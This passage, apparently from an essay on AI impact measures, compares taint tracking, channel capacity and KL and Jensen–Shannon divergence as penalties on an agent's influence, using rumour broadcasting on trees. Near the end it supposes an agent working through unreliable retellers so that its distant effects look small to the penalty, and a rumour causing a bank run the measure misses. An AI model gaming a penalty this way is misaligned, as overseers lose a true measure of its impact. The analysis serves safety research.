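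*Quantitative information flow measurement*, the project page for this work, reports tests on six real programs, three of which had more than 250,000 lines of code. For each program, the researchers chose a kind of information it should keep secret. In some cases, the tool confirmed that the program had kept it secret during the runs they examined. In others, it found unacceptable leaks, including one caused by a previously unknown bug. These results are good evidence that the method works on large programs, but they don't show what a program might leak in other runs.

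Channel capacity could also help separate real attacks from a taint tracker's false alarms. Program input that can choose among eight legitimate places to jump to has 3 bits of influence over the jump, while an attacker who can supply any 32-bit address has 32. A tracker that records only whether the jump address is tainted treats both cases alike.

The data-centre test is harder for this measure because channel capacity describes how much an agent's choice could affect the outcome, not how much a particular action does. An AI with three options has at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits of influence, whichever option it takes. Designers could use this measure to limit what the AI controls, for example by giving it only a thermostat with 16 settings. But a single bit can do enormous harm if it controls the wrong switch, such as the button that electrocutes Vic.

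To score a particular action in bits, designers could compare its forecast with the forecast for inaction. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ P(v|action) log₂ [P(v|action) / P(v|inaction)].

When the variable records only whether an outcome happens, an action that raises the outcome's probability from p under inaction to 1 scores log₂(1/p) bits. Making an ice age certain when it would otherwise have a one-in-a-thousand chance scores about 10 bits. Normal cooling scores 0 if it leaves the forecast unchanged, so the measure passes the test.

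However, bits measure how unlikely an outcome was, not how much it matters. Making one particular ticket win a lottery with 14 million tickets scores about 24 bits, more than twice as much as the ice age. Raising the chance of a war from 50% to 100% scores only 1 bit. If designers want the ice age and the war to outrank the lottery, they have to add weights that reflect what people care about.

Measuring the amount of influence still requires a list of variables. Armstrong and Levinstein reject this divergence for comparing complete worlds because each world includes whether the AI is on. Something certain in one world is then impossible in the other, which makes the divergence infinite. They suggest looking for a bounded alternative. One such measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, never exceeds 1 bit, but it reaches that maximum whenever the two sets of possible worlds don't overlap. A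 comparison of complete worlds would therefore still saturate, giving every plan exactly 1 bit.

### When noise erases the signal but not the marks

Information can also fade as it passes from one thing to another, even while taint keeps spreading. Suppose someone hears a yes-or-no rumour and tells b people, each of whom tells b others, and so on. Each listener has a probability ε of hearing the opposite of what the speaker said. *Broadcasting on Trees and the Ising Model* (Evans, Kenyon and colleagues, 2000) studies when what people heard many steps later still reveals the original rumour.

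After n steps, the rumour has reached bⁿ people, so taint spreads without limit if b is above 1. But each step weakens the link with the original rumour by a factor of 1 − 2ε. If we count "yes" as +1 and "no" as −1, the total at level n averages bⁿ(1 − 2ε)ⁿ above or below zero, depending on the original answer. Random errors make the total vary by about the square root of bⁿ or more. The signal grows faster than this minimum amount of noise only if

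b(1 − 2ε)² > 1.

Evans and colleagues prove that this is the exact threshold for such a tree. Below it, any method's accuracy in recovering the original answer from one level of the tree approaches chance as that level gets farther away. They found it surprising that a weighted majority vote works everywhere above the threshold, even though cleverer methods are more accurate on particular trees.

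With three listeners per person, the value is 1.92 at ε = 0.1 and 0.75 at ε = 0.25. The next table shows what these values mean.

| | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| People at level 10 whom the rumour has reached | 59,049 | 59,049 |
| Average size of the signal in their total | 6,340 | 58 |
| Least typical size of the noise | About 243 | About 243 |
| Chance of recovering the original answer from a very distant level | At least 86% | Approaches 50% |

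At ε = 0.25, the people at level 10 together hold less than 0.06 bits of information about the original answer, and the 3.5 billion people at level 20 hold less than 0.004 bits. A penalty based on information would therefore add almost nothing for them, while a penalty based on footprint size would count them all. Tag decay also discounts distant effects, but investigators have to choose its rate, whereas the discount in an information-based penalty depends on how often people mishear each other.

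The difference set can't settle how much influence the original answer has, because it depends on how we describe the errors. Suppose each listener reverses the message with probability ε. If we change the original answer and keep the same reversals, everyone's answer changes. Evans and colleagues give an equivalent description, in which each listener copies the message with probability 1 − 2ε and otherwise picks an answer at random. If we change the original answer and keep the same random choices, the change reaches only about 58 people on average at level 10 when ε is 0.25, compared with all 59,049 under the first description. Yet both descriptions give the same probability for every pattern of answers, and therefore the same amount of information.

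An agent can make its signal last by reducing the errors. Suppose each speaker repeats the rumour three times, with independent errors, and the listener believes the version heard most often. This lowers the error rate from 25% to about 16% and raises the value for b = 3 from 0.75 to about 1.42, so the original answer can now survive at any distance. A penalty based on information would usefully register this deliberate effort, but it would also encourage the agent to work through people who repeat things badly, since their errors would make its distant effects look smaller.

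Those effects could still be large. Suppose the agent can spread either of two rumours about a bank, and both cause people to withdraw their savings. After enough retellings, almost no information remains about which rumour the agent spread, but the bank has failed either way. The measure can register the failure only if it includes a third option in which the agent says nothing, and if the designers put the bank on their list of variables.
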